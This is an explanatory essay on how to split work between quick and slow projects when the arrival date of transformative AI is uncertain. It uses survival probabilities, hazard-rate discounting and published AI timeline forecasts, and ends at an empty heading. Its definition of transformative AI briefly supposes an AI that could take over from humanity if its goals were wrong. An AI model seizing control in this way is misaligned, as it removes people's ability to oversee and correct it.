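# How to divide effort between near-term and long-term work when the arrival date of a transformative technology is unknown

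## What has to be decided, and how uncertain is the arrival date?

People preparing for a technology that may transform the world usually have to plan without knowing when it will arrive. Decision theory and economics both study choices whose results depend on something the chooser cannot yet observe, in this case a date. Quick work is useful if the technology comes early, but it often achieves little. Slow work, such as founding a research field, can achieve far more if it finishes in time. Most writing on the problem is about advanced AI.

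A policy researcher, for example, might have to choose now between two projects without knowing when AI will transform the world. She can spend a year drafting reporting rules for AI companies, which a ministry is ready to adopt. Or she can write a book on how to govern AI, which would take about five years to plan, write, publish and bring to enough readers to matter. She thinks the book would do several times as much good. If AI transforms the world in 2029, the book will come out after the decisions she hoped to inform. If it does so in 2045, she would have had time for the book, and choosing the rules would have meant giving up the better project for nothing.

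A few terms make her problem precise.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | The moment when the technology begins to transform the world and upsets most earlier plans | Perhaps 2029, perhaps 2045 |
| Timelines | A person's probability distribution over the arrival date | The chance she gives to each year |
| Payoff delay | The time from starting an activity to its having most of its effect | One year for the rules, five for the book |
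| Survival probability, S(t) | The chance that the technology has not arrived by time t | S(5) is the chance that the book is in time |
| Hazard rate | The chance per year that the technology arrives, given that it has not arrived yet | The risk in year four, if years one to three pass without it |
| Direct work | Work on the problem itself | Drafting the rules |
| Growth work | Work that increases later capacity, such as training, recruiting or founding a field | The book, so far as it draws new people in |

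If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the survival probability is S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ). With a constant hazard of 10% a year, S(1) is 0.9, S(2) is 0.81 and S(5) is about 0.59.

An arrival date also needs a threshold, because AI changes the world gradually. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, sets one in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. He defines transformative AI as a system capable enough to change civilisation, such as one that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this point because plans that mature after it will probably be disrupted. Ord accepts that the threshold is vague. He compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at the human level) to a cloud on a mountainside.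 Hikers can't say exactly which step took them into the cloud, but the idea of it was still useful when they were in the valley deciding whether to bring ropes.

Ord's three examples could come years apart, which is a weakness. Forecasts of a more precise milestone would be easier to score, but the researcher would then also have to forecast how that milestone relates to the date after which her book no longer matters.

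### The case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks most people should spread their probability widely over possible arrival dates, rather than join the short-timelines or long-timelines camp, as people tend to do in public debate about AI. He gives two reasons.

Informed people disagree by decades about the arrival date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that an equally competent person sees the matter more clearly, but among equals that happens half the time. A simple way to respect the disagreement is to average the probabilities that different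 forecasters give to each year, which is called a mixture. If one forecaster gives 60% to arrival within five years and another gives 10%, an equal mixture gives 35%, and it keeps some probability on the late decades that the first forecaster had nearly ruled out.

Ord's other reason is that the forecasters' own distributions are already wide. He cites Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, in which every 80% interval (from the 10th to the 90th percentile) was at least 50 years wide. He also cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023, whose pooled intervals ran from years to centuries. This evidence is old for such a fast-moving subject. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, though the distribution was still very broad when Ord wrote.

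Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and is among the best-known people who expect AI soon, is uncertain about when it will arrive. Ord reports his forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. Its most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

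Ord's own distribution has a similar shape and is broader still. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Such an interval leaves 10% on either side of it, so his figures translate directly into survival probabilities:

| Years from 2026 (t) | S(t) | Average hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
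| 3 | 0.9 | 3.5% a year |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5.7% a year |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6.5% a year |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.8% a year |

The last column is calculated from Ord's numbers. Between year 5 and year 12, for example, S falls from 0.8 to 0.5, which is a hazard of about 6.5% a year. The hazard rises at first and is much lower on average after 2038. This is sensible because if AI has still not transformed the world by then, the remaining obstacles are probably harder than they look today. On these figures, the five-year book has a 0.8 chance of being in time, but that probability alone doesn't determine the book's value.

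Kokotajlo's distribution is less kind to the book. Ord divides it by US presidential terms:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | S at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 0.72 |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 0.37 |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 0.24 |
| Later | 24% | |

The year 2031 is in the next term and after Kokotajlo's median arrival date, so a book that takes effect then has a chance between 0.37 and 0.5 of doing so before the technology arrives. He still gave arrival in 2037 or later a probability of almost a quarter.

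### The forecasts of late 2026

By November 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast much earlier, prompted by a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was running roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

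Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI's own contribution had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published the same month, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of that happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

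| Forecast | What has to arrive | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, in Forethought, March 2026 | AI that could take over if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 20% within 5 years; median 2038 | None stated |
| Halstead, in the AI Futures Project update of August 2026 | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
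| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
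| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated for the 2027 figure |

These rows give dates for different events, so they should not be read as a range of opinion about one event. AI could write all of a company's code before it transforms the world, and forecasters disagree about how long the remaining steps would take. In a quarter of his simulated futures, Halstead set no upper limit on the gap between an Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts. thezvi expects the later steps to follow quickly once AI has taken over AI research.

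The AI Futures Project stated in its August update that its forecasts leave out government intervention and other deliberate delays. The policy researcher needs a probability that includes them. If she thinks there is a fair chance that companies or governments will slow development, her S(5) should be higher than the project's forecasts alone suggest.

### How narrow could the distribution be?

Ord's critics have a good reason to favour a narrower distribution, because several forecasting methods now give similar dates. In August the AI Futures Project estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating three quantities: the length of coding task that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every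 five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings. That takes about 21 months and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The other two methods gave nearly the same date, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

The November exercise repeated the pattern with more methods and earlier dates. One method extrapolated AI's research taste, roughly its skill at choosing what to try, and gave July or September 2027. Another extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of its research tasks that AI has automated and gave late 2027. A third used the trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up and gave mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures from the group's full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

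Ord's argument from disagreement assumes that the forecasters who disagree are about equally reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. If the forecasters who expect slower progress have the worse record, an equal mixture of forecasts puts too much probability on late dates.

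This is a serious argument for moving probability earlier, but a weaker one for concentrating it in a few years. The methods agree partly because the same few people chose the parameters for all of them, and in August they conceded that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Much of the November evidence also concerns one company, and Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report. Todd's scores cover a year and a half of progress, which is too little to establish how long the last stretch to transformation will take.

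But other evidence suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares popular forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The data show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends would predict. Within OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends implied.

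The AI Futures Project's own record is perhaps the best evidence for assuming a wide range of arrival dates. In August, even its most aggressive model-based distribution gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress that the group inferred in November. The surprise pointed toward an earlier arrival, but it also showed that the August distribution was too narrow.

A planner can account for both points. If the researcher gives two thirds of her weight to Ord and one third to the November forecasts, and reads the latter as a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, her S(3) drops from 0.9 to about 0.77 at most, ignoring the differences in threshold and condition. That is a large change, but she still has decades to plan for.

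### Why a single year misleads

Planning around a single arrival year treats S(t) as if it dropped from one to zero in that year, when it actually declines gradually. A researcher who adopts Ord's median of 2038 will treat a project that takes eleven years as certain to finish in time and one that takes thirteen as worthless, although each has close to an even chance. If she adopts Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2030, she will treat the five-year book as worthless, although on his distribution it had more than a one in three chance of being finished in time.

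Planning only for the most likely period is no safer. Kokotajlo gave the next presidential term the highest probability, but that was only 35%, so by his estimate a plan built for that term alone would have a 65% chance of being wrong about the date. It would not prepare for arrival in the current term, and it would leave out slow projects that would be useful if the technology arrives late.

A forecast given as a single year is also easily misunderstood. Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five, when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance beyond 25. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and many press reports presented the year in its title as a sharp prediction. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, that their medians were somewhat later,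 and that they did not know exactly when AGI would come.

Medians move quickly, too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Someone who revised their plans after each announcement would have lengthened them in December 2025 and shortened them twice the next year, which is impractical for a long project such as writing a book.

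Ord warns policymakers of two errors. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date is convenient. He imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it will not. A minister who prefers to think about AI in the 2040s makes the same mistake, as does an activist who plans for nothing later than 2027.

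The other error is to wait until the uncertainty resolves. Ord expects it to last until the events are already under way, when only the bluntest responses will remain. The AI Futures Project says another year of evidence should reduce its uncertainty on average but could easily increase it, because the probability spreads over more years if arrival begins to look later. November 2026 shows that informative news can come within a single quarter, so a short wait for a particular piece of evidence may sometimes be worthwhile. But if the researcher waits until she knows the date itself, she will have missed the years in which she could have written the book.

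## How much value does a slow project lose to the chance that it finishes too late?

Suppose that a project does an amount of good V if it takes effect before the technology arrives, and none if it takes effect afterwards. Its payoff delay is d years. With probability S(d) the technology arrives later than that and the project is worth V. With probability 1 − S(d) it arrives earlier and the project is worth nothing. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the basic rule:

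expected value = V × S(d) + 0 × (1 − S(d)) = V × S(d)

Ord applies this to his own writing in Forethought. After *The Precipice* came out, he believed there was no time for another book because the critical moment was too close. He now thinks he overrated that argument. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that the technology arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to pay off keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. Under the same distribution of arrival dates, a three-year project keeps 90% and a 12-year project keeps 50%.

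By the same rule, a slow project beats one that pays off at once if it is worth more than 1/S(d) times as much. The table compares Ord's distribution with Kokotajlo's earlier one, whose median was four years away. Values between the published points are calculated with a constant hazard from one point to the next.

| Payoff delay | Value kept (Ord) | Break-even | Value kept (Kokotajlo) | Break-even |
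|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97 | 1.04 times | 0.90 | 1.1 times |
| 3 years | 0.90 | 1.1 times | about 0.7 | 1.4 times |
| 4 years | 0.85 | 1.2 times | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 5 years | 0.80 | 1.25 times | about 0.45 | 2.2 times |
| 12 years | 0.50 | 2 times | about 0.22 | 4.5 times |
| 25 years | 0.39 | 2.5 times | 0.10 | 10 times |

Even with a median four years away, a five-year project keeps nearly half its value.

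Quick projects take time too, so a slow project needs a little less of an advantage to be the better choice. The policy researcher's reporting rules take one year, so her book has to be worth S(1)/S(5) times as much as the rules. That is 1.2 times on Ord's distribution and about 2 times on Kokotajlo's. If she thinks the book would do three times as much good, she should write it on either distribution. Only the years between the two completion dates affect this comparison. If the technology had an even chance of arriving in the first year, the rules would also lose half their value, and her choice would depend on the chance of arrival in years two to five, given that it had not come in year one.

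The comparison is fair only if both projects take the same amount of work. If the book took all of her working time for five years, she could have drafted five sets of rules instead, finishing one each year. Counting each set as worth 1, their expected value on Ord's distribution is 0.97 + 0.93 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80, or about 4.45. To match that, the book would have to be worth 4.45/0.8, or about 5.6 sets of rules, compared with 5 if there were no deadline. If the book takes only two years of work and the rest is waiting, it would have to be worth 2.4 sets instead of 2. In both cases, most of the required value reflects the other work she could have done in that time, and the uncertain arrival date raises the requirement by between a tenth and a fifth.

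Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. His guess also allows for the extra good that work may do now, while few people are working on the problem. If lateness were the only penalty, the guess would look cautious. His distribution implies that S(10) is about 0.57, so an option with a ten-year delay would have to be only 1.75 times as good as an immediate one, and an option several times as good would easily exceed that.

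### Uncertain completion dates

Projects often finish later than planned, and sometimes earlier. If the completion date does not depend on the arrival date, the expected value is V times the probability-weighted average of S(d) over the possible completion dates. If the book is equally likely to take five years or twelve, it keeps an expected (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65 of its value on Ord's distribution. An author who was certain it would take five years would estimate 0.8.

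Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, work out a case in which the payoff may come early. A blackbird waits beside a bush for its raspberries to ripen, and a flock of crows may eat them first. The berries will most likely ripen at time T, but in each short interval before then there is a small probability, q per unit of time, that they ripen early. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard r, the prospect is worth

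V × [∫₀ᵀ q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT)]

The integral covers the chance of finishing early, at each possible moment, and the other term covers finishing on schedule. With a hazard of 10% a year, a five-year project keeps 61% of its value if it is certain to need the full five years, and 70% if it has a 50% chance of finishing early, spread evenly over the five years.

The two economists then let the bird choose between the raspberries and a bush of blackberries, which hold more calories but will probably ripen later. They prove that even if the bird does better to wait for the blackberries at first, it may later do better to switch to the raspberries. Each day without ripe fruit reduces the remaining chance of an early payoff, and the bird loses more from this when the payoff is larger. Likewise, someone who chose a slow project partly because it might finish ahead of schedule should compare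 the options again once that has become unlikely.

### Benefits over many years

A book has most of its effect around one date, but a trained person does useful work every year. If v(t) is the benefit per year at time t, the expected value is

∫ v(t) × S(t) dt

so each year's benefit counts in proportion to the chance that the technology has not yet arrived. When the yearly benefit is constant, this is the benefit multiplied by the expected number of years before arrival. Of the eleven years from January 2026 to January 2037, a worker can expect about 8.5 before arrival on Ord's distribution and 5.9 on Kokotajlo's.

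Economists have long used the same reasoning about education. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, consider a person who pays for training at the start of life and then earns more every year he survives. If the interest rate is zero, he should keep adding training until the cost of the last unit equals the extra earnings it brings per year multiplied by his life expectancy. If he knew how long he would live, he could choose his training accordingly, and his wealth would be higher on average.

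Trevor Levin, posting as tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, gives an example that is close to the policy researcher's problem. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy or to take an entry-level policy job immediately. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable, and its effect would end after 2036. If she plans around a median arrival date at the end of 2033, she compares seven years of ordinary work with five years at 1.4 times the value, and the options tie exactly. A distribution breaks the tie:

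| Distribution | Job now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival before 2037 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Ord | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Kokotajlo | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The figures are expected years of entry-level work, with the 40% boost included. The degree comes out about 5% ahead on Ord's distribution and about 6% behind on Kokotajlo's. Levin's own calculation with a distribution also puts the degree very narrowly ahead. These margins are too small to decide a career, since an error in the guessed 40% would matter as much as the choice between two quite different forecasts.

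### Work that keeps some of its value after arrival

So far arrival has destroyed everything, which is often too harsh. Suppose that a late project still achieves a fraction w of what it would have achieved in time. Its expected value is then

V × [S(d) + w × (1 − S(d))]

If a book on governing AI would keep a fraction w = 0.3 of its value after arrival, the five-year version keeps an expected 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86 of its value on Ord's distribution. A 12-year version keeps 0.65, compared with 0.5 if it had no value after arrival. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the five-year figure rises from about 0.45 to about 0.61, so w matters most to people who expect early arrival. A textbook on how institutions handle dangerous technologies would probably keep more of its value than a handbook on current chip export rules, even if both take equally long to write.

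### The hazard rate as a discount rate

With a constant hazard rate h, the survival probability is S(t) = e^(−ht). A bank uses the same formula to discount a payment due in t years at an interest rate of h, so someone who may lose a payoff to an early arrival should discount it as if the hazard were an interest rate. Used this way, Ord's hazard rates give continuously compounded discount rates that average 3.5% a year up to year 3, 5.9% from year 3 to year 5, 6.7% from year 5 to year 12, and 1.8% afterwards.

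Dasgupta and Maskin credit this reason for discounting to Yaari (1965), *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Menahem Yaari studied how people should plan their spending when they do not know how long they will live. According to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, most earlier economic models assumed that people die at a fixed and known time. In Barro and Friedman's version of the problem, the consumer multiplies the satisfaction of each future year by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Adding up these products gives the same sum of v(t)S(t), with death in place of the technology's arrival.

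They add a qualification, which they also find in one of Yaari's cases. If people can buy fairly priced annuities and life insurance, uncertainty about their lifespan gives them no reason to prefer spending early. A person with a 10% chance of dying this year can exchange $0.90 now for $1 next year, payable only if he survives. The lower price exactly offsets the risk that he won't be paid. A policy researcher can't make this trade. Nobody will offer her extra influence in the 2040s to make up for the chance that she never gets to use it, so the full discount applies to her work.

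#### Partial losses and the missing date

A closer economic parallel to an arriving technology is the problem of an exhaustible resource that an invention could replace. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, owners of a resource do not know when someone will invent a perfect substitute, such as energy from controlled nuclear fusion. The invention would lower the resource's price from p to p̂. Owners will only hold on to their stock if its price rises fast enough before the invention to make up for that risk. The required rate of increase is

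r + λ × (1 − p̂/p)

where r is the interest rate and λ is the hazard rate of the invention. The bracket is the share of the stock's value that the invention would destroy. The whole hazard counts only if the invention makes the stock worthless, a special case that Dasgupta had earlier studied with Geoffrey Heal, in 1974. If an organisation's work would lose 70% of its present value on arrival, a hazard of 6% a year adds 4.2 percentage points to the discount rate.

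Dasgupta and Stiglitz also show that, in their model, no single "certainty equivalent" date can replace the uncertain date and give the same answer, and that using the mean instead can cause a large error. For example, if hazards are constant within each period, the mean of Ord's distribution is more than 30 years away, because arrival may take a century or longer. A planner who used the mean would consider a 20-year project safe, although S(20) is only about 0.43.

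#### Work that compounds

Some work becomes more valuable the longer it runs, such as a movement whose members recruit others. If its value grows at rate g, the expected value of using it at time t is proportional to e^(gt) × S(t), which increases as long as g is greater than the hazard rate at that time.

Ord's example of compounding is Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give part of their income to charity. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years. Growth from two people to 10,000 averages about 65% a year, which is far above any hazard rate in Ord's or Kokotajlo's distribution. But Ord picked a success in hindsight, and an average over 17 years is weak evidence of how fast the organisation can grow from its present size.

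When a field grows more slowly, whether it gains expected value by waiting depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's figures imply a hazard of about 17% a year during the next US presidential term, so a field that grows by 10% a year would lose expected value by waiting through that term. Ord's distribution implies an average hazard of at most 6.7% a year in any period, so the same field would gain by waiting in every period.

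Comparing the growth rate with only the current hazard can mislead when the hazard rises and then falls. On Ord's distribution, the expected value of work that grows by 5% a year rises to 1.05 times its starting value in year 3, then falls to 0.91 times by year 12. After that the hazard is only 1.8% a year, and by year 17 the expected value has passed its earlier peak. A planner who stopped as soon as the hazard exceeded the growth rate would miss this recovery, although work that continues until year 17 has less than an even chance of finishing before the technology arrives.

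### Uncertainty about the hazard rate itself

Nobody knows the true hazard rate, and averaging the candidates gives the wrong answer. Suppose someone has equal credence in a hazard of 20% a year and a hazard of 2%. The average is 11%, but she should average the two survival probabilities instead:

| Delay | S if the hazard is 20% | S if the hazard is 2% | Average S | Discount rate this implies | S at a flat 11% |
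|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 9.0% | 0.58 |
| 20 years | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 5.3% | 0.11 |
| 50 years | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 3.4% | 0.004 |

Assuming a flat 11% hazard causes only a small error for a five-year project, but it undervalues a 50-year project by a factor of about 45. Nearly all of the longer project's correct value comes from the possibility that the hazard is low.

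Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the general result for interest rates. He was considering environmental projects whose effects last for centuries, over which the return on capital is unknown. He argued that we should average the discount factor, the present value of a dollar at the future date, across the possible scenarios. At more distant dates, scenarios with high rates contribute less to this average, so the rate it implies falls towards the lowest possible one. His proof assumes that the investment is small compared with the economy and that its uncertainty is unrelated to which scenario occurs. It also assumes that the differences between scenarios last, and the effect weakens if high rates tend to drift back to normal.

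Economists have disputed how to average uncertain interest rates, but the dispute does not affect hazard rates, because averaging survival probabilities is the ordinary way to combine chances. The falling rate can also be understood as learning. After five years without arrival, the person in the example would lower her credence in the 20% hazard from 50% to 29%, and her estimate of the current hazard would fall from 11% to 7.2%. After 20 years without arrival, her estimate would be about 2.5%. She can use these lower rates in her plans today because a 20-year project only has value if the technology has not arrived by the time it finishes.

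Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, reached a similar result in biology. Experiments find that people and animals discount rewards at a rate that falls with the delay, whereas a known and constant hazard would give a constant rate. Sozou showed that uncertainty about the hazard could account for this pattern. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives his formula for the case in which the average survival probability is exactly a hyperbola:

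S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This holds when the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k. If k is 10%, then S(10) is 0.50, compared with 0.37 for a known hazard of 10%. After 40 years, the figures are 0.20 and 0.02.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that in Sozou's model, the estimated hazard falls as time passes without the feared event, so the decision maker should become more patient. On this model, the policy researcher should be more willing to finish her book after two quiet years than she was to start it, even ignoring that less work remains. But Sozou assumed that the true hazard is constant, which may not hold for AI. Ord's hazard rises for a decade before it falls, and while it is rising, two quiet years are not by themselves a reason for more patience.

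### Which date counts as too late?

S(t) depends on which event makes a project too late. Ord uses the start of civilisational change. Levin proposes instead to count the time until people make the most important decisions about AI. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and will make others shortly before or after companies develop an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity avoids extinction, it will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities. On this view, the important decisions are spread over many years, so no single date makes a plan worthless.

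Levin illustrates the difference with numbers from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Reading Greenblatt's forecasts roughly, he gets a 50% chance of full automation of AI research and development by March 2031. But in a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a later distribution for when the important decisions will occur:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Still to come at the end |
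|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 85% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 60% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 40% |
| After 2036 | 40% | |

The last column can replace S(t) in the basic rule. A book that takes effect during 2031 would come before about 70% of the important decisions, even though full automation of AI research would more likely than not have happened by then. The master's degree does slightly better than taking the job now if work counts only towards decisions made in the same period. The job covers 60% of the importance up to 2036, while the degree covers 45%, or 63% after multiplying by 1.4. Levin also finds the degree better on these numbers. If early work carries over to later decisions, the two options are nearly equal.

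Unlike a single arrival date, this proposal allows for a project to be too late for one decision and in time for another. A law that governments pass in 2028 may settle how they monitor AI companies, years before AI changes civilisation. A later decision, such as how to share the wealth that AI creates, may still be open after arrival. But the importance of decisions is much harder to forecast. Anyone can check whether AI has automated a given task, but people may never agree which decisions mattered most. Greenblatt's shares are rough judgements from one conversation. They also count decisions after 2036 as open to human influence, which may not be true if AI systems are making them by then. For most projects it is simpler to keep Ord's arrival date and set a value for w, but a researcher whose project is aimed at a particular decision should forecast that decision's date.

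### What the rule leaves out

The formula V × S(d) assumes that V is the project's expected good after allowing for ordinary failure, so a 50% chance that a book finds no readers halves V before we multiply by S(d). It also assumes that the planner cares about the average outcome, with no extra aversion to ending up with nothing, and that the project does not change the arrival date. The last assumption would be false for a treaty to slow AI development.

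The rule also assumes that the payoff delay is unrelated to the arrival date, but AI may link the two. In futures where AI advances quickly, it may also help the researcher write faster, so that her book takes four years instead of five in the cases where a year matters most. This would make the book more likely to be finished in time. Finding a publisher and persuading officials would probably not speed up as much.

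Other considerations need more than a correction to S(d). If ten people are already drafting reporting rules, an eleventh will add less than the first did, so one researcher's best choice depends on what others are doing. A single delay does not capture the value of a project that leaves her free to change course. The rule also uses the same V in every future where the project finishes in time, although a year of work might do more good if arrival is close.

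Levin's example shows how much that last assumption can matter. For illustration, he supposes that, compared with futures where the important decisions come between 2029 and 2036, work does three times as much good where they come earlier and a third as much where they come later. He adapted these multipliers from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question and warns that they may be completely wrong. Applying them raises the weight on the period before 2029 from 15% to 44% and lowers the weight on the period after 2036 from 40% to 13%. By the same simple count as before, taking the job now then scores 87 and the degree scores 60.

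## Does work achieve more if the technology arrives early?

Levin's multipliers reversed his result because they assume that the same year of work does more good in some futures than in others. The good that a unit of work does if a particular scenario comes about is its leverage in that scenario. Leverage is separate from probability, and the value of the work depends on both:

expected value = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

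The expected value of work aimed at a scenario is the probability of that scenario multiplied by the good the work would do if it happened. An unlikely scenario can therefore deserve more attention than a likely one. If early arrival has a probability of 20% and late arrival 80%, a year of work aimed at early arrival is the better choice when it would do more than four times as much good, if the technology arrives early, as a year aimed at late arrival would do if it arrives late.

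Forecasts of AI progress give only p. To estimate L, a planner has to ask how much work other people will do on the problem before the technology arrives, how much an extra year would add to that work, and how much a success would be worth.

### The argument from neglect

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people may be doing too little to prepare for an early arrival of AI, even if it is unlikely. He reasoned that if AI arrives soon, people will have done less work by then, because they will have had fewer years and the field will still be small.

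Recent counts support this premise. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, compared with an estimate of 400 three years earlier, and that the number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year. The author drew these figures from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and says the method overstates staff numbers in the early years. The true growth rate may therefore be higher.

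The argument also depends on diminishing returns. If the thousandth researcher achieved as much as the tenth, the number of others working on the problem would not matter. Diminishing returns are plausible because researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, but the strength of the argument depends on how quickly returns fall.

Cotton-Barratt's other premise is that only people working now can help if AI arrives early. If it arrives late, people who are still at school can work on the problem too. Suppose that 100 researchers think arrival in five years and in ten years are equally likely. If they divide their time evenly for the first five years, they put 250 researcher-years into preparing for early arrival. If the technology has not come by then, all 100 can spend the next five years preparing for late arrival, bringing its total to 750 researcher-years. To give both the same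 total, they would have to spend all of the first five years on early arrival.

The problem may still be impossible to solve in the time available. A shortage of workers makes an extra worker more valuable only if the work has some chance of success, so the next step is to estimate how that chance depends on total effort.

### How much an extra year of work adds

In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. He supposes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D and that people solve it once they have put in D units of effort. Roughly, he counts a problem as this uncertain if no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

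He approximates such a belief by spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. If r is the total effort that people make before they need a solution, then

chance of success = ln(r/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose that D lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of total effort then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Taking the derivative with respect to r gives the value of one more unit:

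marginal chance of success = 1 / (r × ln(y/x))

The logarithm is the same in every scenario, so marginal value is proportional to 1/r. One more researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 1 in 9,200 if everyone else will do 1,000 researcher-years of work, and by about 1 in 92,000 if they will do 10,000. The extra year changes the outcome only if D lies just above what the others will have done. Otherwise they would succeed without it or fail despite it. For the same reason, r has to include future work as well as work already done.

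#### Where the logarithm fails

Cotton-Barratt later looked for the same pattern across whole fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that scientists make first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources of science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns predict. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. But Cotton-Barratt also cites a study that found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors is an imperfect measure of progress, but AI safety is a young field. If its returns also follow a square root, marginal value is proportional to 1/√r. A scenario with ten times as much total effort would then have about a third of the leverage, instead of the tenth that logarithmic returns imply.

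The formula also fails at the edges of the range. If the problem takes at least 5,000 researcher-years to solve, and early arrival leaves time for only 3,000, an extra researcher-year aimed at early arrival is worth nothing. The same can happen when part of the task requires a large, predictable amount of work. A ministry that needs 200 trained inspectors to enforce reporting rules gains little from the first ten, however well designed the rules are.

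### Two models from 2015

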